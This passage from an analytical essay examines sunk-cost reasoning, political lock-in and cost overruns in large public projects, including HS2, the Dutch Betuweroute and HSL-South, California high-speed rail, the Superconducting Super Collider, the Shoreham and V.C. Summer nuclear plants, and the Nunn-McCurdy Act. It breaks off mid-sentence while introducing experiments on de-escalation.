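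This remedy doesn't transfer easily to public works. Dividing the cost helps only if a funder remains free to leave. HS2 depends mainly on one national treasury, which can always find the money for another instalment. Concorde had two funders, but their treaty made it harder for either to withdraw.

The continuation rule is therefore incomplete, because it ignores how finishing a project encourages future promoters. Finishing the £5 billion project after £1.7 billion of spending is £0.2 billion better than stopping. But suppose stopping might deter another promoter from proposing a similar project that would lose £2 billion. If the chance of deterring it is more than 10%, the government should stop. This effect should count like any other future consequence, though it is hard to estimate and no single minister can commit their successors to being strict.

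### When past spending deserves attention

McAfee, Mialon and Mialon argued in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (2010) that information, reputation, and limits on money and time can each make it reasonable to respond to sunk costs.

The informational reason can favour continuing or stopping. Suppose engineers are digging through a ridge that is equally likely to be any whole number of kilometres thick from one to ten. Their chance of getting through in the next kilometre is 10% at the start and 50% after eight kilometres without reaching the other side, so their past effort is a good reason to keep going. A research project might instead have an even chance of being impossible and, if it is possible, a 50% chance of success with each year's work. The chance of success is 25% in the first year but less than 6% in the fourth, after three failures, so the past effort is a good reason to stop, as it was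 for the geologists with their dry wells.

Past spending can also stand in for a lost record of why a project began. *Mnemonomics* (2011) proposes that sunk-cost bias originated as a makeshift aid to imperfect memory. Someone who has forgotten why they started a project may reason that they would not have paid so much without a good reason. Officials who inherit a railway could reason the same way about their predecessors. A low estimate undermines this inference, because the predecessors agreed to pay the announced price and might have refused the real one.

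A government known for finishing its projects may find suppliers more willing to buy specialised equipment for the next one. But the same reputation softens its budget constraint, because project managers and contractors can expect it to cover overruns. Ministers who need the capacity by a fixed date may not have time to start again, even if a better design exists.

The philosopher Robert Nozick made a different case for honouring sunk costs. People who know they hate wasting tickets can buy one in advance to make sure they go to the theatre. Steele (1996), in *Nozick on Sunk Costs*, rejected his criticisms and defended the economists' rule that sunk costs should be ignored. Even if Nozick's method works for theatre tickets, it depends on having chosen a worthwhile goal, and a government that commits itself to a project on a false estimate may not have done so.

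A project may also be worth continuing for a while because the funder will soon know more. Desai and Chulkov (2009) reviewed research on information systems in *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects* and divided escalation into cases that make sense for the firm, cases that make sense only for the manager, and mistakes that serve neither. They doubted that irrational judgement could account for the 40% of such projects that reportedly escalate to some degree. They argued that some firms kept funding projects to gain information or to keep the flexibility to change course later.

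Suppose the £5 billion project has spent £1.2 billion and is expected to need another £3.8 billion. That is above the £3.5 billion limit, so the funder should not commit to finishing. But a £0.1 billion survey would show whether the remaining cost is £2.8 billion or £4.8 billion, which are equally likely. The funder would stop if it were £4.8 billion, but at £2.8 billion, finishing would be £0.7 billion better than stopping. The survey is therefore worth £0.35 billion on average, more than three times its price.

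This justifies paying for the survey, but not building at full speed while waiting for the results. HS2 Ltd expects to spend £153 million on its reset, which includes the new estimates, while its construction settlement averages about £6.3 billion a year. During a pause, contractors would charge for idle crews and might lose skilled workers. But each year of building before the baseline is ready reduces the work left and adds structures that someone would have to make safe if the project were cancelled, so by the time the government has a reliable figure, finishing may be the better choice whatever that figure is.

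### Telling a sound decision from a biased one

Late in a project, sound reasoning and sunk-cost bias both favour finishing, so the decision alone rarely shows which one led to it. The clearest test would be to ask whether the decision would change if past spending had been half as large but the cost to complete, the benefits and the cancellation cost were the same. A sound decision would not change unless the lower figure was evidence about the project's future.

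One sign that a government is reasoning soundly about whether to finish a project is that it can name, before the next estimate arrives, a cost to complete at which it would stop. Such a government also gets the estimate from people who would lose nothing if the project ended, and adjusts it for the errors of earlier estimators. It scrutinises the cost of cancelling as closely as the cost of finishing. Adding a large allowance to the first while accepting the builders' own figure for the second would favour continuation, even if nobody mentioned sunk costs.

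By these standards, HS2 is a poor example of the sunk-cost fallacy. Officials excluded past spending in both 2023 and 2026, and ministers argued mainly from what would happen next. But both decisions relied on weak forecasts. The 2023 decision used a cost to complete that was probably about half the true figure, and the 2026 decision relies heavily on a cancellation cost that nobody can check against experience. The department has published a ratio for continuing, but not how much higher the cost to complete could go before it would recommend stopping. It could publish that figure before the new baseline arrives in spring 2027.

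## How a low-cost approval becomes politically hard to reverse

Concorde was already hard to cancel in 1964, when Britain and France had spent very little on it. The continuation rule cannot explain this, because they could still have avoided almost all of the cost. Governments can commit themselves to a project through plans, treaties and public promises long before they spend much on it, when the cost estimate is usually at its lowest.

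### Formal and real decisions to build

In *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure*, Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010) tried to date the commitment to build two Dutch railways. The Betuweroute is a freight line of about 160 kilometres from the port of Rotterdam towards Germany. HSL-South is the Dutch part of the high-speed route from Amsterdam to Brussels and Paris. In 1996, parliament formally decided to build both. The researchers put the real decision in 1992, when the cabinet began the statutory planning procedure for each line. They judged that reversal was no longer possible in practice after that.

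They looked for four indicators of lock-in:

- Sunk costs, which before construction are mainly years of planning and negotiation.
- A need for justification, where politicians defend a choice against new evidence to avoid losing face.
- Escalating commitment, which they recognised by a fixation on one solution, early agreements, strategic behaviour or political motives.
- Inflexibility and the closure of alternatives.

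The Betuweroute entered a national transport plan in 1990 as the answer to a shortage of rail freight capacity. The chairman of a later government commission said the line was on the agenda before anyone had researched the alternatives. Nobody seriously examined whether barges could carry the freight instead. When critics questioned the need for the line, the cabinet commissioned research into that need but started the planning procedure at the same time. A government research bureau later found that existing capacity was higher than expected, which would have allowed the state to build in phases, but ministers did not change their plans.

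HSL-South had fewer critics and more foreign partners. Ministers from France, Belgium, Germany and the Netherlands agreed on a high-speed network in 1986. International talks then settled that the Dutch section would use mostly new track, built for 300 km/h. The 1994 coalition agreement confirmed the line and its route. Officials still consulted on other options, but those had little chance of being chosen.

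The choice of date makes a large difference to the overrun. These are the published percentages and final costs, with the earlier estimates that they imply:

| | Betuweroute | HSL-South |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 1992 | €2.8 billion | €1.4 billion |
| Estimate in 1996 | €4.1 billion | €3.4 billion |
| Final cost | €4.7 billion | €7.2 billion |
| Overrun against 1996 | 12.7% | 110% |
| Overrun against 1992 | 64.6% | 403.67% |

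About 70% of the Betuweroute's cost growth happened before parliament voted. Members therefore had a fairly accurate price in 1996, but if the researchers are right about 1992, they got that price too late for it to matter. The estimate for HSL-South more than doubled before the vote and then doubled again afterwards, so parliament approved it on a figure that was still far too low.

Some of this growth came from changes to the railways themselves. In Pedestrian Observations' *Early Commitment*, the transport researcher Alon Levy attributes much of HSL-South's extra cost to tunnels that the flat terrain did not require. A fifth of the line is underground, partly to serve Schiphol airport and partly to spare farmland. An overrun measured from 1992 may therefore compare the finished railway with an earlier, simpler plan.

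### How firm was the point of no return?

Cantarelli and colleagues chose the two railways because they were large, well documented and finished or nearly so. This excludes projects that a government considered for years and then dropped, such as the Zuiderzeelijn, a proposed fast railway to the north of the Netherlands that the government abandoned in 2007. If its history also contains early promises, neglected alternatives and ministers reluctant to change their minds, those indicators of lock-in do not distinguish locked-in projects from ones that can still be stopped. One indicator is also close to circular, since the researchers define lock-in as over-commitment and then count escalating commitment as a sign of it.

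The date of 1992 is a judgement about politics, and the paper is not consistent about it. It says withdrawal was no longer an option once the planning procedure had begun. But in discussing later choices about budgets and design, it says politicians could still have withdrawn because construction had not started. A different date would give a different overrun for each line, which could fall between the two figures or outside them.

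In *Perceived risk of lock-in in the front-end phase of major transportation projects*, Cantarelli, Oglethorpe and van Wee (2021) put the question to politicians who had been in office at the time. They contacted 154, and 15 took part. Each ranked 20 statements about the Betuweroute by how much they agreed with them, and the researchers grouped people with similar rankings. This technique, called Q-methodology, identifies different points of view but cannot show how common each one is.

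Four views emerged. One group thought the railway's promoters had shut out alternatives and that parties had put pressure on their members. Another group, mostly from the opposition, saw the railway as a prestige project with flawed finances. On the third view, politicians had discussed the alternatives, but too much had gone into research to drop the plan. This view is weakly supported, because only two people define it and their rankings ran in nearly opposite directions. The largest group, all but one of them from governing parties, denied any lock-in. They thought the Betuweroute was the best solution and that parliament had known enough to choose it.

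Three of the four groups agreed to some extent that parties had informally committed themselves before 1996. Only one agreed that politicians' determination had left no option but to continue, and none agreed that the time already spent had made stopping impossible. The researchers concluded that many decision-makers had failed to recognise the lock-in. But the answers fit about as well with the explanation that politicians could have stopped the line and didn't want to. Supporters of a costly railway have reasons to deny that they were trapped, and politicians seem more prone to escalate than other citizens. But if researchers treat such denials as a symptom of lock-in, it is hard to see what answer could count against the theory.

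### Starting early as a strategy

A parliamentary inquiry, quoted by Cantarelli and colleagues, found that when the Dutch cabinet started the planning procedure for the Betuweroute in 1992, it made the project harder to reverse, "exactly as the Cabinet had intended". Ministers also told parliament that there was no time for delay.

Robert Moses, who built parks, bridges and highways in New York for four decades, relied on an even smaller first step. Robert Caro's biography, *The Power Broker*, reports that he often said, "Once you sink that first stake, they'll never make you pull it up." A stake costs almost nothing to drive or remove, so neither expense could keep a project alive. If the tactic works, it is because politicians no longer need a reason to start building, and opponents must instead persuade them to abandon something the public has seen begin.

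Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, described a more expensive method in a 2013 newspaper column. The city's Transbay Terminal was about $300 million over budget, and Brown wrote that "we always knew" the first estimate was too low and that in civic projects "the first budget is really just a down payment". R Street Institute's *Desperate rail gambit* quotes his advice to start digging and make the hole so big that the city has to find the money to fill it. A longer extract in *An Example*, an August 2013 blog post, shows that he thought the same of the Central Subway and the Bay Bridge. Unlike Moses's stake, a large hole adds a real cost to cancelling the project, because the city can't leave it open.

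Brown had spent decades in California politics, so his column is good evidence that at least one insider regarded deliberately low estimates as normal. It is weaker evidence about any particular estimate, because he wrote it for effect after leaving office and cited no documents. Both men also had a reason to remember the projects that survived.

### Agreements that survive a higher price

An early agreement may hold even before construction begins. Robert Cialdini and colleagues showed this on a small scale in *Low-Ball Procedure for Producing Compliance* (1978). The procedure is named after a car dealers' trick of winning a customer with a good price and then raising it. In the first experiment, the researchers asked students to take part in a psychology study. Some learned at once that it started at 7 a.m., and 31% agreed. Others agreed first and then learned the time. They were free to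 change their minds, but 56% still said yes. On the morning of the study, 53% of the second group turned up, compared with 24% of the first.

The students had spent nothing and built nothing, so the result can't be a sunk-cost effect or a sensible response to a lower cost to complete. That makes it relevant to the years between approval and construction. A further experiment suggested that the first decision had this effect only when people felt they had made it freely. In 1981 Jerry Burger and Richard Petty found that the effect also depended on the same person making the first request and returning with the worse terms, as if people felt an obligation to the requester more than to the task.

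Some Dutch political parties supported the Betuweroute railway on condition that private investors would help pay for it. That money never came, and by the time this was clear, the project was too far along to abandon. Several parties felt deceived, but the railway went ahead.

The students in the experiment decided alone, within minutes, whether to turn up early one morning, whereas a parliament decides collectively over several years, with an opposition that has every reason to point out that the price has risen. A railway agency that returns to the same committee for more money resembles Cialdini's researchers fairly closely, but after an election many of the committee's members will have made it no promise. Low-balling could help to explain why the politicians who approved a project stand by it, but it cannot explain why their successors do.

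### Who loses when a project stops

A project has more defenders when successors inherit it than it had when it was approved. Suppose five firms bid for a £1 billion construction contract with equal chances of winning. If the government drops the project before choosing, each firm loses a one-in-five chance, worth £200 million in expected business. Once the government has signed, the winner stands to lose the whole £1 billion. The total at stake is the same, but the loss would now fall on one firm with a workforce in known towns. If cancelling would save the country £2 billion, that saving would be spread across 30 million taxpayers at about £67 each, so few of them would campaign for it.

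Co-funding can also give a government more reason to continue. Suppose a railway needs another $4 billion to finish and is worth $3 billion to a state's residents, and the national government will pay half the remaining cost, but only if the work continues. The country as a whole would do better to stop, but the state would gain by continuing because it would pay $2 billion for something worth $3 billion. When the partner is a foreign government, stopping can bring legal claims and diplomatic trouble, as British ministers feared with Concorde. The Dutch agreement with Germany over the Betuweroute's cross-border connection gave later Dutch cabinets a similar reason to continue.

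Franklin Spinney, a Pentagon analyst, argued in *Defense Power Games* (1990) that the American defence establishment deliberately creates political defenders for its weapons programmes. Officials and contractors first understate a weapon's future cost, which he called front-loading. They then spread subcontracts over as many congressional districts as they can, which he called political engineering. When the true cost emerges, members of Congress who vote to cancel the weapon are voting against jobs in their own districts.

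If Spinney is right, members with more of a weapon's contracts in their districts should be more likely to support it. James Lindsay tested this on votes about nuclear weapons programmes in *Parochialism, Policy, and Constituency Constraints* (1990), and found that members' views on defence policy predicted their votes far better than local economic interests did. This is evidence against the simple version of Spinney's claim, but it doesn't refute it, because nuclear weapons divide politicians by ideology more than most projects do, and a few members may decide a close vote. If a contractor spread work across almost every district, there would also be little difference between districts to measure.

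The same groups can make a project more expensive. On Pedestrian Observations, Levy argues that local politicians and residents' groups demand tunnels, detours and extra stations once they know that the government can't easily withdraw. Levy thinks this explains more of HSL-South's cost than the psychology of its planners. If so, lock-in is a cause of overruns as well as a result of low estimates, and a government that announces its commitment early makes the project more expensive.

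### California high-speed rail

In 2008 Californians approved a $10 billion bond for a high-speed railway from San Francisco to Los Angeles, due to open by 2020. The estimated cost was then $45 billion according to CalMatters' *California high-speed rail fails to accomplish most of its legislative goals* (2026), or $33 billion according to Genbeta's *EEUU sigue soñando con su tren de alta velocidad* (2026). The higher figure probably includes planned extensions to Sacramento and San Diego. The bond covered less than a third of either estimate, so it was much like a down payment.

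Voters also approved the line before engineers had finished the environmental design. Maps published for the vote showed trains passing through Palmdale, a desert suburb north of Los Angeles. Later work found that this route would need tens of kilometres more tunnel than planned. Levy writes that by then Los Angeles County had based housing plans on the Palmdale station and fought to keep it.

The true scale of the cost emerged before construction began. In November 2011 the state's High-Speed Rail Authority raised its estimate to $98.5 billion, then cut it to $68.4 billion the following April, largely by planning to share existing commuter tracks near the two cities. Unlike Cialdini's students, voters turned against the project, and 59% said they would now vote against the railway in a mid-2012 poll by the University of Southern California and the *Los Angeles Times*. A few weeks later the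 state senate released the first construction money anyway, with 21 votes, the minimum needed. Refusing would have cost California more than $3 billion in federal grants.

Those grants also largely decided where building began. They came mostly from the 2009 economic stimulus, and the federal government required the state to spend them by September 2017 in the Central Valley, the farming region between the two cities. The state also had engineering reasons to start there. The land was flat and fairly cheap, trains could run at full speed, and ordinary trains could use the track if the rest was never built. But most of the passengers live at the two ends, so a line through the middle is worth much more once it reaches one of those ends. Building the middle first therefore gives supporters a good argument for each extension.

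Work started in Fresno in January 2015. According to Genbeta, a 2018 state audit found that the authority had signed construction contracts before it had all the land or had settled who would move pipes and cables, and that the resulting delays added to the cost.

In February 2019 the new governor, Gavin Newsom, had a chance to cancel the railway. He told the legislature that there was no path yet to a complete line between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and that he would concentrate on the Central Valley section from Merced to Bakersfield. He refused to abandon the project because that would waste the billions already spent and leave only broken promises and lawsuits. He added that he did not want to send $3.5 billion back to President Trump. His appeal to the billions already spent was a sunk-cost argument, but lawsuits and repaid grants would be future costs of cancelling.

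In mid-2025 the federal government withdrew $4 billion from California's high-speed railway, citing a missed deadline for ordering trains, according to CBS News' *California High-Speed Rail's CEO resigned*. California sued, promised a judge that it would order the trains by a new date, and missed that date too. It dropped the case in December 2025, saying the federal government was "not a reliable partner", and turned to private investors, as CalMatters' *Head of California high-speed rail agency resigns amid travel expenses scandal* reports. The legislature nevertheless promised the railway $1 billion a year until 2045 from the state's auctions of carbon permits. Federal grants had helped to start the project, but California's willingness to continue without them suggests that they were not what kept it going by 2025.

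The authority's 2026 business plan puts the cost of the full line at $126 billion to $231 billion, roughly three to five times the 2008 estimate of $45 billion, without adjusting for inflation. The section from Merced to Bakersfield alone would cost $35.7 billion. The authority has identified about $39.3 billion for it, but much of that money will arrive too slowly. Its inspector general warned in August 2026 that cash could run out by December 2027, and expected the section to be finished in September 2034 instead of 2032–33 as planned, according to Streetsblog California's *Choudri Announces Resignation at California High-Speed Rail Authority* (2026). New climate rules could also halve the state's carbon revenue.

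None of this had stopped the work by November 2026. Crews were building 119 miles of the line in the Central Valley, and the contractor was due to start laying track on 30 November. On 28 October the board agreed to buy three trains for $772.1 million, half the number in its earlier plan. The chief executive, Ian Choudri, resigned the same day, amid a scandal over consultants' travel expenses. The board also approved environmental documents for the southern end of the route, though Welk (2026), in *Special Report*, puts the cost of the line from Bakersfield to Anaheim at $50 billion and says the state would build it last.

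Reliable information about the cost may become harder to get. In September Newsom vetoed a bill that would have let the inspector general hire more specialist staff. Three of the office's eight full-time posts were vacant at the time, according to La Opinión's *El tren bala de California suma un nuevo problema en plena construcción* (2026).

Days after the election, three groups campaigning for the railway launched a petition asking Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, to build it faster. Streetsblog San Francisco's *Action Items* (2026) reprints their case. They cite the progress already made and describe the remaining engineering as relatively straightforward, although the long mountain tunnels towards both cities are still to come. But local support has limits. Eleven mayors in the Central Valley and Southern California wrote to oppose a proposal that would have let the rail authority collect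 sales and property taxes near the line. The authority has since disowned the proposal.

California is probably less locked in to its railway than the debate over it suggests. By February 2026 it had spent about $15 billion, or 12% of the lowest current estimate for the full line. That spending is a reason to look carefully at the cost of finishing the Central Valley section, but hardly a reason to build the other $90 billion of railway, nearly all of which the state could still avoid. Levy predicts that California will neither finish the line nor formally cancel it, because cancelling would be embarrassing and letting the project drag on would be a less visible failure.

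### Deception or honest error

Researchers who study large projects have long disagreed about whether promoters set such estimates too low on purpose. In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl analysed 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of them, and the average overrun was 28%. They reasoned that forecasters making honest mistakes would overestimate about as often as they underestimate, and would improve with experience, yet the record had not improved in 70 years. They concluded that the best explanation was strategic misrepresentation, meaning that promoters understate costs to win approval.

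Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* (2013) that honest errors need not cancel out among the projects governments build, because governments choose projects partly by their estimates. Suppose ten possible railways would each cost £1 billion. Honest forecasters estimate five at £0.8 billion and five at £1.2 billion, so they are right on average. A government that builds only those estimated at £1 billion or less will build the first five, and every one will overrun by 25%. The other five are never built, so their overestimates don't appear in the statistics. Selection has much less effect when a government approves nearly everything put before it. It also doesn't explain why treasuries that have seen this pattern for decades don't correct for it.

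Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui objected in 2018 that an overrun measured from the decision to build includes the cost of everything that clients, residents and regulators add later, so it can't show that the first estimate was dishonest. HSL-South's tunnels were one such addition. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that politicians rely on the figure they have when they decide, and that forecasters who know railways tend to acquire extra tunnels should allow for some. This is a fair defence of the baseline, but it supports a charge of poor forecasting better than one of lying. Moving HSL-South's baseline back from 1996 to 1992 makes dishonesty even harder to show, because it gives politicians four more years in which to change the project.

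Flyvbjerg's collaborators are less categorical than the 2002 paper. In *Cost Overruns in Large-scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects*, Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010) reviewed the literature and found that political explanations were the most prominent, a result that reflects which explanations researchers favour as well as what happened in the projects. Their study of the two Dutch lines, published the same year, concluded that technical explanations matter more than Flyvbjerg had allowed. The most direct evidence that an underestimate was deliberate would be an internal forecast higher than the published one, which overrun statistics alone cannot provide, however many projects they cover.

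Lock-in can happen whether or not anyone lied, because contractors and treaty partners have the same claims in both cases. Intent does affect how soon the true cost becomes known. Someone who knows an estimate is false has a reason to start work quickly and delay reporting the real figure, while someone who made an honest mistake may correct it as soon as they find it, if that wouldn't hurt their reputation too much. But a deadline can do as much damage without any deception. California signed contracts before it had the land, when it stood to lose federal money by waiting.

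Levy proposes that governments commit late. Civil servants would design a railway almost completely, with several routes still open, and politicians would vote only when major revisions had become unlikely. He says Germany and the Nordic countries already work roughly like this. A later vote would rest on a better estimate, whatever the motives behind the first one, and local interests would have less time to exploit a promise. But detailed design costs money, some of it for lines that nobody will build, and a government that dislikes a good project can keep asking for more studies.

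## What has stopped projects already underway

Funders sometimes abandon large projects after spending billions of dollars on them. The British government dropped the northern leg of High Speed 2 before building much of it. The United States Congress cancelled the entire Superconducting Super Collider in October 1993, when a fifth of the work was done.

### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider was a particle accelerator that would have smashed protons together in a 54-mile tunnel under Texas so that physicists could study the origin of matter. Opponents said its estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion in five years (Los Angeles Times, 1993). Roy Schwitters, who directed the laboratory, later told the Texas television station KIII that "lowballing" the first design may have been a fatal flaw. The designers had left out important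 parts because they expected to build at Fermilab, an existing accelerator laboratory near Chicago. A one-centimetre change to the opening of the beam tube then added $1 billion. Schwitters was describing a wrong assumption about the site more than a deliberate underestimate, although "lowballing" usually means the latter.

Officials also announced a cost limit and then exceeded it. In 1989 a senior Energy Department official said the government would build the collider for $5.9 billion or not at all, according to the American Institute of Physics's news service (AIP 1993). The estimates kept rising, but work continued for another four years.

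By October 1993 the project had spent about $2 billion and dug 14.7 miles of tunnel, according to Time's *The $2 Billion Hole*. Finishing would have cost about $9 billion more, while Congress set aside $640 million for closing the site. Ignoring salvage value, the continuation rule therefore justified finishing only if the machine was worth more than about $8.4 billion. If the first estimate had been right, finishing would have cost another $2.4 billion, and the machine would have needed to be worth only about $1.8 billion. Nobody could reliably price the physics, but the overrun had made it much harder to argue for finishing.

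The House of Representatives first voted to end the project in 1992, by 232 to 181, but the Senate rescued it. In June 1993 the House voted against it again, by 280 to 150. The House rejected it a third time in October, by 283 to 143 according to the American Physical Society's history *October 1993*, and its supporters in the Senate gave up. President Clinton signed the bill but called the decision "a serious loss" for physics, according to Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993).

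The collider had suppliers and university researchers in many states, but most of the construction was in one. Members of Congress were at first attracted by the promise of 15,000 local jobs, according to another report in the Los Angeles Times (1993), and more than 20 states competed for the site. Politicians in all of them could hope for those jobs until the Energy Department chose Texas in 1988. After that, most had much less to gain. A state that wins a contract alone will fight hard to keep it, but Texas had only 30 of the 435 votes in the House. In the same week of June 1993, the House kept the space station by one vote, according to AIP (1993). The station had the support of NASA's established centres and contractors in several large states.

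The collider lacked other protections that had helped Concorde. Foreign governments had contributed very little, so no treaty prevented its cancellation. The 1992 election had brought more than 100 new members into the House, and they had no earlier vote for the collider to defend. Congress also had to approve money for it every year, so opponents needed to win only one of those votes to stop it. Some physicists opposed it because it competed for research money. In 1993 the energy secretary dismissed the consortium running the project for failing to track costs and schedules, which probably made the project's latest estimate harder to believe.

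Supporters of the Super Collider appealed to what the country had already put in. Senator J. Bennett Johnston listed ten years, three presidents, $2 billion and 10,000 employees, and complained that "all of a sudden the country loses its nerve". Senator Dale Bumpers replied that he would rather spend that year's $640 million on addressing the causes of crime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Measure to Kill Super Collider Goes to Clinton*. That money went to shutting the project down instead, so the savings would come only in later years. According to the American Physical Society's history, cancellation did not bring more money for other areas of physics.

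### The Shoreham nuclear power station

Congress stopped the collider while most of its cost was still avoidable, but the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) gave up its Shoreham nuclear power station, on Long Island, New York, after finishing it. LILCO announced the station in 1966 at an estimated $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion, about seventy times the estimate, while American consumer prices rose less than fourfold.

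Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, used the station's history to examine a temporal model of escalation, in which different forces keep a project going at different stages. Expected profits get it started. When the results turn bad, the people in charge want to recover the loss and justify their choice. If the project lasts long enough, it becomes tied to the organisation's politics and survival, which can sustain it after the economic case has gone.

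Shoreham fits this sequence fairly well. In the 1960s nuclear power looked safe and dependable, and a utility could reasonably expect it to be profitable. By 1977 the estimate had passed $1 billion, according to News 12's *Power of the People*, and LILCO kept asking regulators for higher rates. By the 1980s it had borrowed so much for the station that writing it off could have bankrupted the company. A new chief executive took over in 1984 and continued with Shoreham, so replacing the person in charge was not enough to stop the project. The psychological stage is the hardest to establish, because Ross and Staw could document only what LILCO did and said, and executives who hoped to avoid bankruptcy would have acted much like executives who could not admit a mistake.

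On cost alone, a finished power station should be the hardest project to abandon, because almost nothing remains to be paid. Shoreham was finished, but local and state opposition threatened the benefits of running it. In 1983 Suffolk County, where it stood, decided that the area could not be evacuated safely after an accident and refused to take part in emergency planning, and Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county. Federal regulators still licensed the station in 1989, but LILCO would have had to run it despite opposition from the state, which controlled its prices.

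The state then made it riskier for LILCO to continue and less costly to stop. It created a public authority with the power to take over the company. In May 1988, LILCO agreed to sell the $5.3 billion station to the state for $1 and pay more than $400 million to dismantle it. In return, it would stay in business with guaranteed rate increases of 5% in each of the next three years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. The state also expected the higher rates and a large tax write-off to restore LILCO's credit rating, so that it could refinance $2 billion of debt more cheaply (Los Angeles Times, 1988). That agreement never took effect, but LILCO and Cuomo signed another in February 1989, also for a $1 sale.

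LILCO's managers could accept closure because the settlement removed the threat of bankruptcy, mainly by moving the loss to other people. An audit by the New York State Comptroller concluded that LILCO's customers had financed its return to financial health. When a public authority bought the company in 1998, it took on or refinanced $3.2 billion of older debt, most of it tied to Shoreham, according to Newsday. Customers paid for decades for the station, which never supplied them, and the authority expected to pay off the last of its debt from the purchase in 2026.

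### Two reactor projects after one bankruptcy

In March 2017 the reactor maker Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy while building four of its AP1000 reactors, two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina and two at Vogtle in Georgia. Westinghouse had promised fixed prices for most of the work. Its bankruptcy passed the risk of further overruns to the owners, who had to make new estimates and decide whether to continue.

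The private utility SCE&G owned 55% of the two reactors under construction at V.C. Summer, and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper owned 45%. Together they had spent about $9 billion. Santee Cooper had spent about $4.7 billion of that, including interest, and calculated that finishing its share would cost another $6.7 billion, for a total of $11.4 billion, with the second reactor not ready until 2024. In July 2017 its board voted to suspend construction. SCE&G had been considering whether to finish one reactor, but didn't want to do so alone, and abandoned both the same day.

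At Vogtle, the main owner, Georgia Power, recommended continuing construction, and in December 2017 the five elected members of Georgia's utility regulator unanimously agreed. The regulator's own staff had advised that finishing was no longer economic on the terms the company proposed. Georgia Power then expected to pay roughly another $4 billion for its 46% share, after compensation from Westinghouse's parent company, Toshiba, but it paid about $3 billion more than that. The reactors entered service in July 2023 and April 2024, about seven years late. The whole project cost more than $30 billion, compared with an original estimate of about $14 billion.

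Several differences could explain why only one project survived. The federal government had guaranteed $8.3 billion of loans for Vogtle, which the owners would have had to repay early if they stopped, while V.C. Summer had no such loans. Georgia Power belonged to Southern Company, one of the largest American utilities. Santee Cooper had no shareholders to absorb a loss and would have had to recover any further overrun from its customers. Two projects are too few to show which difference mattered most.

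The owners of Vogtle also had a formal chance to stop. Their agreement required holders of at least 90% of the project to approve continuing if its cost rose by more than $1 billion, which it did in 2018. Oglethorpe Power, one of the smaller owners, held out for a limit on its share of future increases. Georgia Power agreed to pay more of them, and the owners voted to continue.

Customers bore much of the loss in both states. SCE&G had already raised its rates nine times to pay for V.C. Summer, under a 2007 state law that let it charge customers during construction. After Dominion Energy bought SCE&G's parent company in 2019, those customers still had to pay about $2.3 billion over 20 years for reactors that would never supply them with power. In Georgia, where customers did get working reactors, the regulator allowed Georgia Power to recover about $7.6 billion from them, and the company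 absorbed about $2.6 billion.

V.C. Summer is also a real case of managers hiding bad news to keep a project going. By early 2016, a review the owners had commissioned from the engineering company Bechtel had found that the construction schedule was unrealistic. SCE&G's executives did not share the review with state regulators. The parent company's chief executive, Kevin Marsh, later pleaded guilty to fraud and went to prison. The bankruptcy ended the concealment and gave the owners someone else to blame. Without such an event, a parliament or board that relies on its own managers to report a failure may not learn of it until much later.

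Abandonment may not have been final either. In January 2025, with demand for electricity growing again, Santee Cooper invited proposals to finish the reactors. That autumn it chose Brookfield, an investment company that part-owns Westinghouse. Under the terms they outlined, Brookfield would first study whether to go ahead, and would pay Santee Cooper $2.7 billion if it did. A decision to proceed would not mean that the owners were wrong to stop in 2017, when they expected lower demand and had just lost their builder.

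### A law that forces a decision

The United States has tried to make cancellation the default for weapons programmes that run far over budget. Under the Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982, a major defence programme has a critical breach when its cost per unit reaches 25% above the current baseline or 50% above the original one. The defence department then has 60 days to either end the programme or explain the overrun and certify that the programme is essential to national security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). Congress added the original-baseline test in 2006 because officials could avoid a breach by adopting a new baseline. Since 2009, the law has presumed that a programme with a critical breach will end unless the department certifies it.

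Programmes rarely end this way. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* counts 24 critical breaches between 2007 and 2015. *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight*, a paper from POGO, a campaign group that wants a stricter law, counts only four programmes that the act ended over roughly the same period. If each of the four had one critical breach, about one breach in six led to termination. In an earlier count starting in 1997, Congress's audit office found 74 breaches of either kind in 47 programmes. It could identify only one programme, a reconnaissance helicopter, that the department had cancelled because of repeated breaches, as Serbu reported for Federal News Network. The department had also ended several others over cost on its own initiative, so the act's record understates how often weapons programmes stop.

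A low rate of termination doesn't prove that officials were biased, because a breach is a poor sign that a programme should stop. Suppose a new aircraft costs $10 billion to develop and $100 million each to build. An order for 100 costs $20 billion, or $200 million per aircraft. If the government halves the order, the total falls to $15 billion but the cost per aircraft rises to $300 million, which is a critical breach. The Congressional Research Service reports that cutting orders directly caused some breaches. More than half of the breaches between 2012 and 2021 also came during production. By then the department had already paid for most of the development, so the continuation rule often favours buying the weapon.

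The Sentinel nuclear missile is the largest recent test. In January 2024 the Air Force reported a critical cost breach, and in July the defence department put the cost at about $141 billion, 81% above the 2020 estimate. The department still certified the missile, saying that it was essential, that no cheaper alternative would meet the requirement, and that it deserved priority over the programmes that would lose money to pay for it. It also ordered a restructuring and withdrew the approval that had let Sentinel enter full development. In June 2025 the Congressional Research Service still listed Sentinel among the weapons the department was set to buy.

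Sentinel was still years from production, so most of the $141 billion was avoidable and past spending can hardly explain the decision. The existing missiles dated from the 1970s, and the government had long ago decided to keep missiles in silos. Officials took that for granted, so they compared Sentinel only with other ways of doing the same job. The act required them to explain the overrun and rework the programme, but the department that wanted the weapon also decided whether it was essential.

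### Experiments on getting people to stop

Psychologists have tested cheaper ways to make decision-makers stop. In the best-known comparison, Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, tried six techniques on people whose first investment had gone badly. Three reduced the next investment:

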